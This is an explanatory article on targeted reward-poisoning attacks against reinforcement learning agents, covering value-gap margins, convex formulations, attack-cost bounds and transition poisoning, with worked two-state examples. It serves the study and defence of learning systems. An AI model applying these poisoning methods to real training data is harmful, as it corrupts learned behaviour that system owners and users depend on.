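# Value-gap constraints and penalty methods in attacks on reinforcement learning

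## What is a learner's value estimate, and what does it mean to poison it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, works out how to behave from rewards. The learner takes an action, receives a number as its reward, arrives in a new situation and acts again. Over many steps it comes to favour the behaviour that brings the most reward. Rewards are the learner's only guide to what it ought to do, so a person who can tamper with them, or with the record of what followed each action, can change what it learns. Security researchers call this poisoning. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses how the learner should behave and then looks for the smallest alteration that will make it behave that way.

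Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) gave the targeted problem a clean mathematical form in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. Others had already poisoned supervised learners, which learn from labelled examples, and multi-armed bandits, which have several actions but only one situation. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because an action taken now affects which rewards are available later.

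### From rewards to a policy

The usual model of the learner's environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ before it is added to the learner's total. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

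The state value V(s) is the discounted total of rewards that a learner can expect if it starts in s and follows a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the learner takes action a first, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks on learners that use neural networks, give the standard recursion for both, the Bellman equation: the value of a choice is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the learner lands next. For the best possible policy it reads

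Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The best policy picks, in every state, the action with the largest Q-value.

The smallest example in Ma and colleagues' paper has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the learner where it is and gives a reward of 1. "Move" takes it to the other state and gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. A learner that always stays collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so Q(stay) = 10 in both states. A learner that moves once and then always stays gets 0 now and rewards worth 10 starting one step later, so Q(move) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 less than Q(stay).

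A computer reaches the same figures by starting with every Q-value at 0, putting these values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeatedly feeding the results back in. The Q-values of stay and move are 1 and 0 after one round, 1.9 and 0.9 after two, and 2.71 and 1.71 after three. The gap between them is 1 from the first round on, although the values take dozens of rounds to get close to 10 and 9.

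The learner in this example does not have the environment's true transition probabilities or mean rewards. It estimates them from a batch of four records, one for each state-action pair. Each record gives a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed a given pair, and mean rewards by averaging the rewards recorded for that pair. It then solves the Bellman equation as if these estimates were correct, which is why the literature calls it a "certainty equivalence" learner.

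Altering the recorded rewards therefore alters the Q-values, and the policy changes once two Q-values in the same state swap order. Suppose an attacker lowers only the reward for staying in A, from 1 to 0.85. Staying in A forever is now worth 0.85/0.1 = 8.5, while moving to B and staying there is still worth 9, so the learner leaves A. A change of only 0.15 to one reward overturns a value gap of 1 because a learner that stayed would lose 0.15 at every step. The attack also lowers the value of moving from B to A from 9 to 8.1, because A is now worth 9 instead of 10.

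Ma and colleagues prove that, with the transitions fixed, each table of rewards corresponds to exactly one table of optimal Q-values, and vice versa. An attacker can therefore choose the Q-values it wants the learner to have and solve the Bellman equation for the rewards that produce them. Ma and colleagues use this method to make the learner move in both states. How much they must change the rewards depends on the margin by which the Q-value of moving has to exceed that of the alternative.

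### Poisoning, deception and sabotage

Poisoning happens while the learner is still learning. Other attacks leave the learned policy unchanged and alter its inputs when it is used. In one example that Ma and colleagues describe, a program plays the video game Pong and the attacker changes pixels in the image of the board. The program misidentifies the current state and plays the move that would suit a different one, but its policy does not change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage and "evasion" for altered inputs to a finished model. Poisoning requires access during training, which *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes is not always feasible.

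The boundary is less clear for systems that keep adapting after deployment. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that work out how to act from recent experience. An attacker can poison these agents' rewards at test time, because they do some of their learning then.

Attackers also have different goals. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) separates non-targeted poisoning, which drives the learner's expected reward as low as possible, from targeted poisoning, which teaches it a policy fixed in advance. The adversaries in the in-context work are non-targeted. They minimise the agent's return under a soft budget, regardless of how the learner fails. A targeted attacker must make the target action's Q-value exceed that of each alternative in every state. This requires two inequalities in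 the two-state example and 400 in a problem with 100 states and five actions.

The target policy also need not be bad. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) note in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching and differs from it only in intention. Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training material that leads a learner to a desired result.

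### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker may alter, what it knows and when it acts. In Ma and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may change the rewards in the batch but not the states, actions or next states. Rakhsha and colleagues also let the attacker change the transition probabilities, so the learner sees some next states more often than it would in the true environment. They consider this threat more natural than reward poisoning in inventory management, where supply and demand determine the next state. Making an action less likely to lead to a valuable state lowers its Q-value through the second term of the Bellman equation, even though its reward stays the same. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds action poisoning, in which the attacker replaces the agent's action before it takes effect.

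Attackers are commonly divided into white-box attackers, who know the environment's rewards and transitions, and black-box attackers, who must infer them from samples. NIST, however, reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data and model, and calls partial knowledge grey-box. By that standard, the attacker in Ma and colleagues is close to white-box, since it has the original data and knows how the learner forms its estimates. The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues would count as grey-box, since it knows the true rewards and transitions but not the learner's algorithm. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes an attacker with far less knowledge, who starts out knowing nothing about the rewards or transitions and knows only that the learners have certain performance guarantees. NIST defends the strong white-box assumptions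 as a way to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker who poisons a batch of data acts once, before learning begins. An online learner gathers its own experience, so the attacker intercepts feedback as it arrives. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward at each step, and passes the learner a substitute reward. The paper gives training on an untrusted simulator as a practical example. An online learner may never settle on one policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues measure the attack's success by the share of steps on which the learner departs from the target policy.

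An online attacker can also respond to the learner's progress. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack non-adaptive if each change to the reward depends only on the current state, action and next state, and adaptive if it also depends on the learning process. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, adaptive attacks can succeed in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while non-adaptive attacks need exponentially many.

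### What an attack costs

Attack cost is the distance between the poisoned rewards and the true ones, as measured by a norm. The sum norm (ℓ1) adds up the absolute changes, the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the maximum norm (ℓ∞) takes the largest absolute change.

Suppose that one pairing of state and action occurs 100 times in a batch, and that the attacker wants to raise its average reward by 1. It can add 1 to every record or add 100 to a single one. A learner that averages ends up with the same estimate in both cases, but the costs differ:

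| Change to the batch | Sum | Euclidean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 added to each of 100 rewards | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 added to one reward | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ma and colleagues prove that the even shift is never larger under any of these norms. They also found that an attacker who minimises the sum norm can produce a sparse attack, one that changes only a small fraction of the batch and so could be harder to detect.

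The choice of norm tends to depend on the setting. Rakhsha and colleagues consider the maximum norm more suitable when the learner plans offline, and the sum norm more relevant online, where each intervention adds to the attacker's total. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues accordingly add up the absolute changes over every step of every episode. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the attacker picks the reward function closest to the original in Euclidean distance. Zhang and colleagues limit the maximum norm instead of penalizing it, so no single change may exceed the limit. Attack sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare, especially because some researchers count records, others state-action pairs, and others time steps.

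For each state and action, Rakhsha and colleagues measure the change to transitions by adding up the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities. They then combine this total with the change in reward, weighting the two separately. As the weight on transitions grows without limit, the attack reduces to changing only rewards.

### Reward shaping

Some changes to the rewards are harmless by design. Reward shaping is a standard technique in which an engineer speeds up learning by adding extra rewards as hints. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions are safe. The engineer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Along any path, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, because the learner loses on leaving each state what it gained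 on entering it, after discounting. The remaining term is the same whatever the learner does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that each optimal Q-value in state s drops by Φ(s). The gaps between the Q-values of different actions in that state therefore stay the same.

Ma and colleagues tried this on their two-state example, using each state's optimal value, 10, as its potential. This adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to every reward, so the reward becomes 0 for staying and −1 for moving. The Q-values also become 0 and −1, still 1 apart, and the computation reaches them in one round. The learner still stays, although all four rewards have changed by 1, a Euclidean distance of 2 from the original rewards. The poisoned data that make it move in both states change the rewards by the same distance.

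Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards may alter the optimal policy. The exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which scales the gaps without reordering the actions. In the two-state example, raising the reward for staying in A from 1 to 1.05 leaves the policy unchanged, but raising it to 2 makes the learner leave B.

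The guarantee may not hold when a task can end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that subtracting the same constant from every reward is potential-based shaping with a constant potential. This does not change the optimal policy if the task runs forever. If some actions end the task, however, a learner can avoid later deductions by finishing early, so the optimal policy can change. The usual remedy is to set the potential of terminal states to zero.

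Shaping also gives an attacker a choice of poisoned reward functions. Adding a potential-based term to any one of them does not change the value gaps it creates, so the attacker can choose the equally effective function that changes the original rewards least.

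## Which value gap does the attacker demand?

Most targeted attacks on a reinforcement learner require the target action's Q-value in every state to exceed that of every other action by at least a fixed margin, ε. Two other constraints sound similar. An upper gap, G, caps the same difference, so that no other action looks much worse than the target action. A bound on true performance loss limits how much reward the learner gives up in the unaltered environment by following the target policy instead of the best one.

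The two-state example shows how much these can differ. When Ma and colleagues poison it so that the learner moves in both states, the learner values moving at 10 and staying at 9, which satisfies both a margin of 1 and an upper gap of 1. But moving earns nothing in the true environment, so a learner that always moves collects 0 instead of a possible 10, a true performance loss of 10. The target policy determines this loss. Neither ε nor G affects it, because both only limit differences between Q-values that the learner computes from poisoned rewards.

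The standard attack problem has no term for true performance loss, which matters most to people who change rewards with good intentions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) describes a designer who wants to change the rewards only a little so that an agent adopts one of a set of admissible policies, and who also wants that policy to do well under the original rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* measures the same kind of loss from the defender's side and calls it "attack influence".

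Only the margin, a minimum gap, is standard, and some authors simply call it a "value gap". *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) uses the term for a minimum gap of ε between the target actions and the others. A gap many times larger than ε also satisfies the constraint.

### Why a strict preference is not enough

A learner picks the target action as soon as its Q-value is the largest, by however little. The obvious demand is therefore the strict inequality Q(s, π†(s)) > Q(s, a), where π†(s) is the target action in state s and a is any other action. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, posed the problem without a margin. They define the set of all Q-tables in which the target policy's action is the best in every state, and the attacker has to bring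 the learner's Q-table into that set. (Their learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so the best action is the one with the lowest value.)

There is no smallest reward change that does this, because any change that works can be made slightly smaller and still work. Suppose that, in both states of the example, the attacker raises the reward for moving from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the reward for staying from 1 to 0.5. The change has a Euclidean norm of 1, and both actions are now worth 5, so the learner may pick either. Changing each reward by an extra 0.005 makes moving the better action and raises the norm to 1.01. An extra 0.0005 instead of 0.005 would also have been enough, with a norm of 1.001. The norm of a successful attack can get arbitrarily close to 1 but can't reach it.

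In mathematical terms, the set of successful Q-tables is open, which means that it does not contain its own boundary. The cheapest point would lie on that boundary. Ma and colleagues solve the problem by replacing the open set with a smaller, closed one, which they call the ε-robust target Q polytope. For a fixed ε > 0, it consists of all Q-tables such that

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, for every state s and every action a other than π†(s).

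A polytope is a region with flat sides, and here each inequality gives one side. The region includes its boundary, so a smallest attack exists, and the target policy is the only optimal policy for every Q-table in the region. But requiring a gap of at least ε rules out some attacks that would have worked with a smaller gap, so the attacker may need a larger attack.

A margin also protects the attack against the learner's errors. If each of the learner's estimated Q-values is off by less than ε/2, the target action still has the highest estimate. For an online learner that maximises its average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected share of steps at which the learner departs from the target policy. With everything else fixed, this bound is inversely proportional to the margin.

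Reward functions that favour the same policy can teach it at very different speeds. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) generated about ten million random reward functions, of which 5,000 made a chosen policy optimal. It ran Q-learning, a common algorithm that updates its Q-values after each step, for 10,000 steps on each of the 5,000. The learners differed significantly in how quickly they came to prefer the chosen policy. The experiment did not isolate the margin, so other features of the rewards may account for part of the difference.

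Because Q-value gaps scale with the rewards, a margin of 0.1 may be strict in one environment and negligible in another.

### The attack as a convex program

Ma and colleagues start from a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that has another one among its constraints. The attacker minimises the change to the recorded rewards, subject to the condition that the learner, which is itself maximising expected reward, ends up with the target policy and no other. Problems of this kind are often hard. For the learner in question, though, the inner problem reduces to a few equations. Write r⁰ for the original list of recorded rewards and r for the poisoned one. The attacker chooses r, the learner's estimated reward table R̂ and its Q-table Q so as to

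- minimise the cost ‖r − r⁰‖, in whichever norm the attacker prefers, subject to three conditions:
- R̂(s, a) is the average of the poisoned rewards recorded for s and a;
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′));
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every a other than π†(s).

Here P̂ stands for the learner's estimated transition probabilities, which are fixed numbers because the attacker changes only rewards.

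The Bellman condition differs from the equation for optimal Q-values only in that Ma and colleagues replace the maximum over next actions, which is not linear, with the target action's Q-value. They can do this because the margin condition already guarantees that the target action has the largest Q-value in every state. All the conditions are then linear in the quantities that the attacker chooses, and a norm is convex, so the whole problem is convex. Any solution that no small adjustment can improve is therefore the best solution overall, and standard software can find it.

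This argument depends on fixed transitions. If the attacker may also change the transition probabilities, the Bellman condition multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values, and the problem is no longer convex in general. Rakhsha and colleagues make the problem convex again by not letting the attacker change the rewards or transitions of the target actions.

### The two-state example with any margin

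The two states in the example are symmetric, so the attacker can treat them alike. Suppose it raises the moving reward from 0 to x and lowers the staying reward from 1 to 1 − y. Both states then have the same value, so future rewards add the same amount to both Q-values. The gap between the Q-values is therefore the difference in immediate reward, x − (1 − y), and a margin of ε requires x + y to be at least 1 + ε.

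The Euclidean cost is the square root of 2x² + 2y². For a given sum of x and y, the cost is smallest when the two are equal, so each reward moves by (1 + ε)/2 and the total cost is 1 + ε. The reward for moving becomes (1 + ε)/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that collects this reward at every step values moving at ten times the reward, or 5(1 + ε), and values staying at ε less.

| Margin ε | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Q(move) | Q(stay) | Euclidean cost |
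|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 15 | 13 | 3 |

Ma and colleagues used ε = 1 in their experiment, which gives Q-values of 10 and 9. These are the same numbers as before the attack, with the two actions swapped, so someone who looked only at the value of the learner's best action would see no change. This is a coincidence of the chosen margin. At ε = 0.1, the best value falls from 10 to 5.5.

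The margin does not fix the level of the Q-values either. Suppose the attacker leaves the reward for moving at 0 and lowers the reward for staying to −1. The gap is again 1, but the Q-values are 0 and −1, and the cost rises from 2 to about 2.83. An online attacker may still prefer this version because it changes the reward only when the learner does not take the target action. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues restrict their attack in the same way, leaving the target action's reward unchanged in every state the target policy visits.

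In every row of the table, the value of staying is exactly ε below the value of moving. The attack that changes the rewards least always leaves at least one rival action exactly ε below the target action, unless the original rewards already meet the attacker's demand. If every gap were larger than ε, the attacker could move all the rewards slightly back towards their original values and still satisfy every inequality, so a smaller change would have been enough. Other rivals may be much further below the target, often because they were poor choices to begin with. Ma and colleagues plotted the learner's two Q-values for state A as it solved the Bellman equation on the poisoned data, and the path ended exactly on the edge of the polytope.

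### Which states and which actions

Ma and colleagues demand the margin in every state, including states where the choice of action makes no difference. In one of their grid worlds, an agent loses 1 or 10 points in each cell it walks through until it reaches a goal, where it stays forever and earns 0 whatever it does. All actions at the goal therefore tie, but the target action there is "go up", so the attacker has to raise the reward for going up to break the tie.

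When they minimised the sum of absolute changes, with ε = 0.1, the solver changed only that one reward, raising it by 3.27. The agent could then keep collecting reward at the goal, so arriving early earned it more reward. It therefore took the shorter route the attacker wanted, through two of the 10-point cells.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask for less, requiring the margin only in states that the target policy visits. Their attacker maximizes ε rather than fixing it in advance, while leaving the target action's rewards unchanged and keeping the reward parameters within a size limit. They count the environment as robust if the largest margin is 0, because the learner then has no reason to distinguish the target policy from its rivals.

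The attacker may also accept any of several actions in a state, as Zhang and colleagues allow for certain states. In their proof, they pick the acceptable action that was best before the attack and make it better than every unacceptable one, so the acceptable actions need no margin over one another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also allow several acceptable actions, but only if all the acceptable policies visit the same states. Otherwise the learner might prefer an acceptable action that leads to a state the attacker has not secured, and the attack could fail from there.

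### A margin on whole policies

Rakhsha and colleagues apply the margin to policies instead of actions. They give each policy a score, which for a discounted learner is its expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. In the poisoned example, the policy of always moving has a value of 10, so with γ = 0.9 its score is 1. The target policy is "ε-robust optimal" if its score is at least ε higher than that of every other deterministic policy.

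Taken literally, this means checking a condition for each policy. With 100 states and five actions, there are 5¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker need only check the target policy's neighbours, meaning the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, of which there are 400 in this example.

The proof uses an identity that links scores to Q-values. Let the neighbour take action a in state s and otherwise follow the target policy. Then

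score(target) − score(neighbour) = μ(s) · [Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a)],

where both Q-values assume that the learner follows the target policy afterwards, and μ(s) is the discounted share of time that the neighbour spends in s. In words, each visit to s costs the neighbour the Q-value gap, and μ(s) counts the visits.

The poisoned example with ε = 1 confirms this. Suppose the learner is equally likely to start in A or B, and consider the neighbour that stays in A but moves from B. If it starts in A, it remains there. If it starts in B, it spends one step there, which counts for a tenth of its discounted time, and the rest in A. On average, it spends 0.95 of its discounted time in A. It earns 0 in A and 1 in B, so its score is 0.05, against 1 for the target policy. The score gap is 0.95, which equals the neighbour's share of time in A multiplied by the Q-value gap of 1.

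Now suppose that the target policy beats all its neighbours by at least ε. By the identity, its action has the larger Q-value in every state, so it is the only optimal policy. A policy that differs from it in several states is therefore not optimal, and can be improved by switching to the target action in at least one of those states. Repeating such switches until only one difference is left never lowers the score, and the result is a neighbour, which scores at least ε less than the target. The original policy therefore also scores at least ε less than the target.

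This proof assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability. The two-state environment satisfies this assumption because the learner starts in a random state. If the learner always started in A, a policy that stayed there would never visit B.

Two papers can both report ε = 0.1 and impose quite different requirements, because one may set the margin on scores and the other on Q-values. A score gap of ε requires a Q-value gap of at least ε/μ(s) in state s, where μ(s) is the share of its discounted time that the neighbour spends in s. If that share is 1 per cent, the target action in s must be better by at least 100ε. A uniform margin on Q-values, by contrast, produces only a tiny difference in score in states that the learner seldom sees.

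*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* uses the score version and derives the form of the attack that changes the rewards least in Euclidean distance. It proves that the total change is a weighted sum of contributions from the neighbours whose scores are exactly ε below the target's. Each contribution raises the rewards of the state-action pairs that the target policy uses more than that neighbour does, and lowers the rewards of those it uses less. Neighbours with a larger gap contribute nothing. In the two-state example, both neighbours are exactly ε below the target, and their contributions add up to equal increases for moving and equal decreases for staying.

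### Can the attacker also cap the gap?

An upper limit on the gap would add the condition Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a) ≤ G to the margin condition. G must be at least ε, or the two conditions contradict each other. If it is, an attacker who can choose any reward table can always meet both, because reward tables and optimal Q-tables correspond one to one.

Ma and colleagues prove the correspondence in two steps. Given a reward table, each round of the Bellman computation brings any two candidate Q-tables closer together by at least the factor γ, so there is only one table at which the computation can settle. In the other direction, solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives a single answer:

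R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

The correspondence is also stable. With γ = 0.9, changing every reward by at most 0.01 changes each Q-value by at most 0.1. Huang and Zhu established a similar limit for Q-learning, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) concludes that an attacker cannot shift the learned values far with a tiny perturbation.

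The attacker can meet both conditions by giving the target action the value c in every state and every other action the value c − g, for some g between ε and G. All states then have the value c, so the rewards don't depend on the transition probabilities. The target action's reward is (1 − γ)c, and every other action's reward is (1 − γ)c − g. These rewards produce the chosen gap in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the attacker may change rewards without limit, it can therefore attain every upper gap G ≥ ε, including G = ε, where every other action's value is exactly ε below the target action's. Ma and colleagues use the case c = g = ε to show that their problem always has a solution. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), an earlier version of the work by Rakhsha and colleagues, contains a matching result for learners that maximise average reward.

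The cap is a linear condition, so the problem remains convex, but the cap can increase the attack's cost. Suppose the two-state example has a third action, "wait", which keeps the learner where it is and gives a reward of −5. With ε = 1, the optimal attack is the same as before. It doesn't change the reward for waiting, which has a Q-value of 4, 6 below moving. With a cap of G = 3, the optimal rewards become 0 for moving, −1 for staying and −3 for waiting, and the Euclidean cost doubles from 2 to 4. Half of the squared cost comes from raising the reward for waiting, which does not help change the learner's choice.

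This may be why such caps seem to be absent from the standard formulations. The most similar constraint comes from game theory. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) considers a game between two players with opposed interests. A third party changes the payoffs so that a chosen pair of strategies becomes the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The third party can also require the value of the game to lie within a given range.

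The strategies may also be random mixtures of actions. All the actions in a player's mixture must then have exactly the same expected payoff, so the gap between them is zero. The algorithm makes every action outside the mixture worse by at least a fixed amount. The range limits the game's apparent value, but not how far an excluded action's payoff may fall below that of the actions in the mixture.

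If poisoned rewards must lie between 0 and 1, all Q-values in the example lie between 0 and 10, so no gap between them can exceed 10. The largest margin that the attacker can create in both states at once is much smaller. Adding the gap in A to the gap in B cancels the future values and leaves the two rewards for moving minus the two rewards for staying. That difference is at most 2, so the smaller gap is at most 1.

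An attacker that leaves the rewards for moving at their true value of 0 cannot create any margin, because it can lower the rewards for staying only to 0, which gives a tie. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found a general version of this limit for learners that train in episodes. Changing rewards is enough to force any target policy when rewards are unbounded, but when they are bounded, the attacker must also manipulate the learner's actions to guarantee success.

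## How much must be changed, and when can the target not be forced?

An attacker who may change rewards without limit can force any target policy on the certainty-equivalence learner, so the only open question there is the price. Ma and colleagues bound it from both sides with quantities that the attacker can compute from the clean data. In each state, take the Q-value of the best action other than the target action, subtract the target action's Q-value and add ε. The shortfall D is the largest result over all states, or 0 if none is positive. If the batch holds T records and the rarest state-action pair appears n times, the smallest attack satisfies

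½(1 − γ) · D · n^(1/α) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · D · T^(1/α),

where α is 1 for the sum norm and 2 for the Euclidean norm. For the maximum norm, both powers equal 1.

The lower bound holds because if no average reward changes by more than c, no Q-value changes by more than c/(1 − γ). To make up a shortfall of D, the gap between the Q-values of the target action and its best rival must grow by D. One of the two Q-values must therefore change by at least D/2, which requires some average reward to change by at least (1 − γ)D/2. The upper bound comes from raising every target action's Q-value by D/2 and lowering all the others by D/2. The reward needed to produce a Q-value equals that Q-value minus γ times the expected value of the next state, so no reward has to change by more than D/2 + γD/2.

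In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the shortfall is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2. The batch has four records, one for each pair, so the Euclidean bounds are 0.1 and 3.8. The true cost is 2. The shortfall and the true cost both equal 1 + ε at any margin, so the true cost is always 20 times the lower bound and a little over half the upper bound.

The bounds are this far apart because the shortfall leaves out something important. An example compares two target policies for the same environment, one that moves in both states and one that leaves A but stays in B. It uses the maximum norm and a margin so small that a tie is nearly enough.

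| Target policy | Shortfall D | Bounds on the largest change | Smallest that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in both states | 1 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Leave A, stay in B | 1 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.05 |

For the second policy, the attacker lowers the reward for staying in A to 0.95, raises the reward for moving out of A to 0.05 and raises the reward for staying in B to 1.05. Staying in A and leaving it are then both worth 9.5. Small changes are enough because the learner, once in B, collects the small bonus at every later step. A learner that moves back and forth forever never settles in a state where it can collect such a bonus, so the attacker has to make moving itself look as good as staying.

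Rakhsha and colleagues use a measure that does separate the two cases. They compute Q-values assuming that the learner follows the target policy, not the optimal one, from the next step on. Under "always move", a single stay earns 1 more than moving. Under "leave A, stay in B", a single stay in A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and leaving at once is worth 9, a difference of only 0.1. The attack succeeds if the attacker lowers each rival action's reward by slightly more than that difference. In both cases, the total change is twice the minimum in the table.

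### Costs in the published experiments

Ma and colleagues report each Euclidean cost next to the norm of the original rewards:

| Task | Attack cost | Norm of original rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with costly cells | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% |
| Grid world with two goals | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3.4% |
| Simulated vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% |

In the first grid world, which has the shortcut through the 10-point cells, the sum-norm attack changed only one reward. Under the Euclidean norm, the solver spread the changes out, raising rewards along the shortcut and lowering them along the agent's original route, with larger changes near the start. It still raised one reward at the goal by 2.139, which accounts for about two thirds of the squared norm of the changes.

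The second grid world has a nearby goal worth 1 point and a more distant one worth 2. Each step subtracts 1 point, so the agent heads for the nearby goal, and the attacker wants it to go to the distant one. The two options differ little in value before the attack, which helps explain why a small change is enough.

A controller learns to apply forces to the vehicle, which moves in a plane, from 400 records of random driving. It models the vehicle's motion as linear in its state and the applied force, and uses a quadratic loss. On clean data it drives the vehicle to the origin. The attacker wants the vehicle to stop at (0, 1) instead, and the poisoned controller matches this target policy to the precision the paper reports. The target policy is nearly the same as the clean one except for a constant term.

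This attacker cannot make the controller learn every policy. The controller always applies a force that is a linear function of the vehicle's position and velocity, so changing the rewards can only teach it a linear policy, and only one that is optimal for some quadratic loss. Ma and colleagues therefore choose a loss function for the attacker and use its optimal policy as the target. The exact attack problem is hard to solve here, so they solve a stricter convex version, and the true minimum may be below 0.73.

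The ratios in the table are a poor guide to how vulnerable a task is, because a large constant part in the rewards makes any attack look small. In the two-state example, the attack changes the rewards by 2 and the original rewards have a norm of 1.41, so the ratio is 141 per cent. Adding 100 to all four rewards leaves the Q-value gaps and the size of the required change the same, but lowers the ratio to 1 per cent.

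### Changing the transitions as well

An attacker who can also alter transition probabilities has a second way to make an action look bad: send the learner somewhere worse after it. Rakhsha and colleagues weigh the two kinds of change with prices, C_r per unit of reward and C_p per unit of probability. Shifting a probability p from a good next state to a bad one changes two entries in the transition table, so it costs 2p · C_p. It lowers the action's Q-value by γp times the difference in value between the two states. Lowering the Q-value by the same amount through the reward costs C_r times that amount. Changing transitions is therefore cheaper whenever

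γ · C_r · (value of the good state − value of the bad state) > 2 · C_p.

With the settings in their offline experiments, C_r = 3, C_p = 1 and γ = 0.99, the two states must differ in value by more than about 0.67. Their upper bound on the attack cost comes from an attack that applies this rule. For each rival action, it first moves probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one, for as long as this adds less to the attack cost than lowering the reward would. It then lowers the reward by whatever amount is still needed. Their lower bound falls as the spread of state values grows, because a wide spread makes each shift of probability more effective.

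An attacker who can change only the transitions may be unable to force the target policy. In the two-state example, a learner that always moves earns 0 at every step, whichever state it lands in, so both states are worth 0 under the target policy. Staying once earns 1 and then leads to a state worth 0. No transition probabilities can make moving the better choice, because there is no bad state to send the learner to.

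Rakhsha and colleagues found such a limit in a chain of four states, where the reward depends only on the state and the target policy always goes right. An action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state is random. They could not find a transition-only attack once the margin, measured on policy scores, exceeded 0.75. A policy's score is the average of the four state rewards, weighted by the time spent in each state. Changing the transitions alters the weights but not the rewards, so it can create only a limited gap between two policies' scores. Attacks that could also change rewards remained feasible at every margin tested, though larger margins required larger changes. Combining both kinds of change often required much less total change than using either alone.

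The combined attack takes much longer to compute than the reward-only attack. With 100 states, an approximate solution took 273 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the reward-only attack. The convex version, which leaves the target actions unchanged, splits into a separate small problem for each non-target action in each state and took 1.3 seconds.

An attacker can also change a learner's environment indirectly, through another agent in it. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi et al., 2023) studies an attacker who changes how the learner's peer behaves during training. The learner's rewards and next states depend partly on what the peer does, so changing the peer's policy changes both. The attacker can only produce environments that some behaviour of the peer would bring about, and there may be none among these that favours the target policy.

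### Paying only when the learner deviates

An online attacker's changes to the feedback add up over every step, and this reverses the ranking of attacks. If the attacker used the smallest offline attack on the two-state example, at ε = 1, it would have to change the feedback by 1 at every step, even long after the learner had adopted the target policy. Lowering only the reward for staying, by 2, requires less total change once the learner stays on fewer than half of the steps.

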